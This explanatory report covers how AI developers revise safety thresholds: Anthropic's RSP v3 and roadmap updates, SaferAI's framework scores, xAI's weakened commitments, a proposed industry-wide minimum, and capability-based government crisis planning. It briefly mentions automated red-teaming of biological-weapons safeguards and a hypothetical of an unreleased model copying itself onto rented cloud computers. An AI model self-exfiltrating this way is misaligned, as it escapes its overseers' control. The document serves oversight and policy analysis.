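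Anthropic has continued to revise its plans since October. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company met a goal it had planned to reach by January 2027. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards and compared it with the outside researchers it pays to do the same. The page keeps the original goal and target date, so readers can see that the company did not lower the goal, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met it.

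In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market listing. The article is an AI-written summary based on the newspaper's headline and introduction, so it is weak evidence of what caused the change.

### What other companies' frameworks leave out

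SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. Ten companies scored 10% or less for describing how a newly discovered risk would change their risk models. No company clearly committed to adding red-team findings to its risk models. Under frameworks like these, a company could discover an unexpected danger in testing, fix the immediate fault and leave its risk assessment unchanged.

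Meta was the clearest exception, with a score of 75%. It allowed for new areas of risk and promised to design new tests for them. But this process starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so a model that removed one bottleneck would not trigger it, even if it greatly increased the risk.

Ten of the 12 also scored 10% or less for monitoring changes in the outside world ($D$), such as more skilled attackers. They mostly tracked their own models ($C$).

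The scores measure only what companies promise in writing, and a company may have better internal procedures than it publishes. The evaluation also covers Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite. That version received full marks for specifying precisely when to test models, while seven companies scored 10% or less.

### Can companies move thresholds when they become inconvenient?

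If companies can revise thresholds, they can also weaken them when a competitor is about to release a better model. In its February 2025 framework, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI dropped that promise in the August 2025 version and replaced "would" with "may" in several places, without a clear explanation. California's law on frontier AI may add to the temptation, because a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework and can reduce that risk by promising less.

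Anthropic made a larger change to its commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Otherwise, Anthropic may delay the model but has not promised to.

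Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This is plausible if rivals are close behind and less careful, but any company in a race can make the same argument about its rivals. The policy partly guards against abuse of this argument by requiring Anthropic to state when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the oversight trust must approve the Risk Report.

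Critics object that a promise loses its value if the company can withdraw it when it becomes a burden. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. A reader commenting on the essay *responsible scaling policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The essay itself, written by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says that one aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A company has less reason to hurry if it can drop the requirement when the safeguards are late.

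*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, partly defends the change, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Honesty helps an assessor, who should not count a safeguard that is unlikely to survive competition. But the assessor then has to raise the risk estimate to account for the lost protection.

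Some revisions to a threshold are hard to classify as either corrections or concessions. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met if AI progress doubles in speed and AI's own contribution plausibly caused the doubling. In July 2026 the company clarified that it would not count a case where overall progress stayed steady or slowed, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Its reasoning is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress does not resemble. Yet the change also rules out one way of crossing the threshold. Outsiders can debate the reasoning because the company published it. They would learn more if companies tested each new model against both the old and new thresholds for a while, which would show whether a revision had changed the result.

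### A common minimum

In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposed countering competitive pressure with a minimum threshold for all companies and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could set stricter limits but could not gain an advantage by setting looser ones. The paper acknowledges that enforcement would require an oversight body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences.

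For misuse, the proposal defines the minimum by expected harm instead of a test score, so the threshold can respond to changes in the domain. Suppose the limit were $1 billion of added harm a year, and a model increased the success rate of 100 yearly attacks by two percentage points. If each success caused $400 million in damage, the added harm would be $800 million, which is within the limit. If a defence then failed and the model's contribution rose to three points, the added harm would be $1.2 billion. The same model would now exceed the limit, but assessors would know this only if somebody had updated the estimate.

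For automated AI research, the researchers propose measuring the rate of progress, establishing a normal trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. They think this covers the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, though those thresholds differ widely. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the speed of progress. OpenAI gives the example of a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

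A common minimum is most promising where companies already describe similar dangers. The researchers consider agreement feasible at roughly OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks, but not at its Critical level, which has no equivalent at the other two companies. They also describe their cyber figures as illustrative. An inaccurate common minimum would repeat the same error at every company and could take longer to change than one company's policy. Any common minimum would therefore need its own review triggers and a published record of revisions.

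### Preparing to respond without predicting the event

Even a good system of triggers will miss some events. In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues proposed that governments spend less effort on predicting which AI crisis will happen and more on finding out how they could respond to many different ones. This approach, called capability-based planning, has long been used in defence and homeland security. "Capability" here refers to a government's abilities rather than an AI system's.

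Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, a government can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down.

The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and dangerous concentration of power. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, planners vary three either-or features, such as whether the harm is intended, which gives eight combinations in each class. In an earlier US exercise, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, and this lack of variety skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat.

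For each scenario, planners then ask whether each government capability applies, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can then choose a rule, such as giving priority to capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire. Like robust decision-making, this method does not require a single set of trusted probabilities.

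In a pilot, coordination within government and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most of these rules. The order changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright. Coordination within government then qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use. In most cases, officials could not have used a capability in time without earlier preparation.

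These results are only a demonstration, because the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each. Developers also cannot use the method to decide whether to release a model, because it does not estimate how much the model adds to the risk. The method is most useful for risks that an assessment may have missed, since a working procedure for shutting down rented computers could help whether criminals or AI agents were using them.

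This exercise also needs triggers, and Mengesha and colleagues want governments to repeat it whenever conditions reach signposts agreed in advance. But the list of useful capabilities may change more slowly than a risk estimate. For example, a new model could double the estimated chance of an attack without changing who needs the authority to respond.

### Does constant revision delay decisions?

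A government that waits for the latest assessment may never decide. If a full review takes four weeks and events trigger a new one every three weeks, reviewers fall further behind each month. Officials who dislike a decision could also delay it by repeatedly asking for updates. Anthropic's rushed evaluations suggest that speeding up reviews can make them worse.

Most triggers do not need a full review. An assessor can first spend a day checking whether the new information could change the decision. Suppose a regulator will restrict a model if it adds more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the current estimate is 0.1 points. A new test result that might raise the estimate to 0.15 can wait until the next scheduled review, but one that might raise it to 0.6 needs a full review right away.

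The regulator should also decide in advance what happens during a review. It might allow continued use of a model hosted on a company's own servers, with closer monitoring, because the company can still withdraw access. It might require a developer to delay an open-weight release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Waiting also has drawbacks, particularly if defenders need the model, so the rule should set a deadline by which the regulator must decide with the evidence it has.
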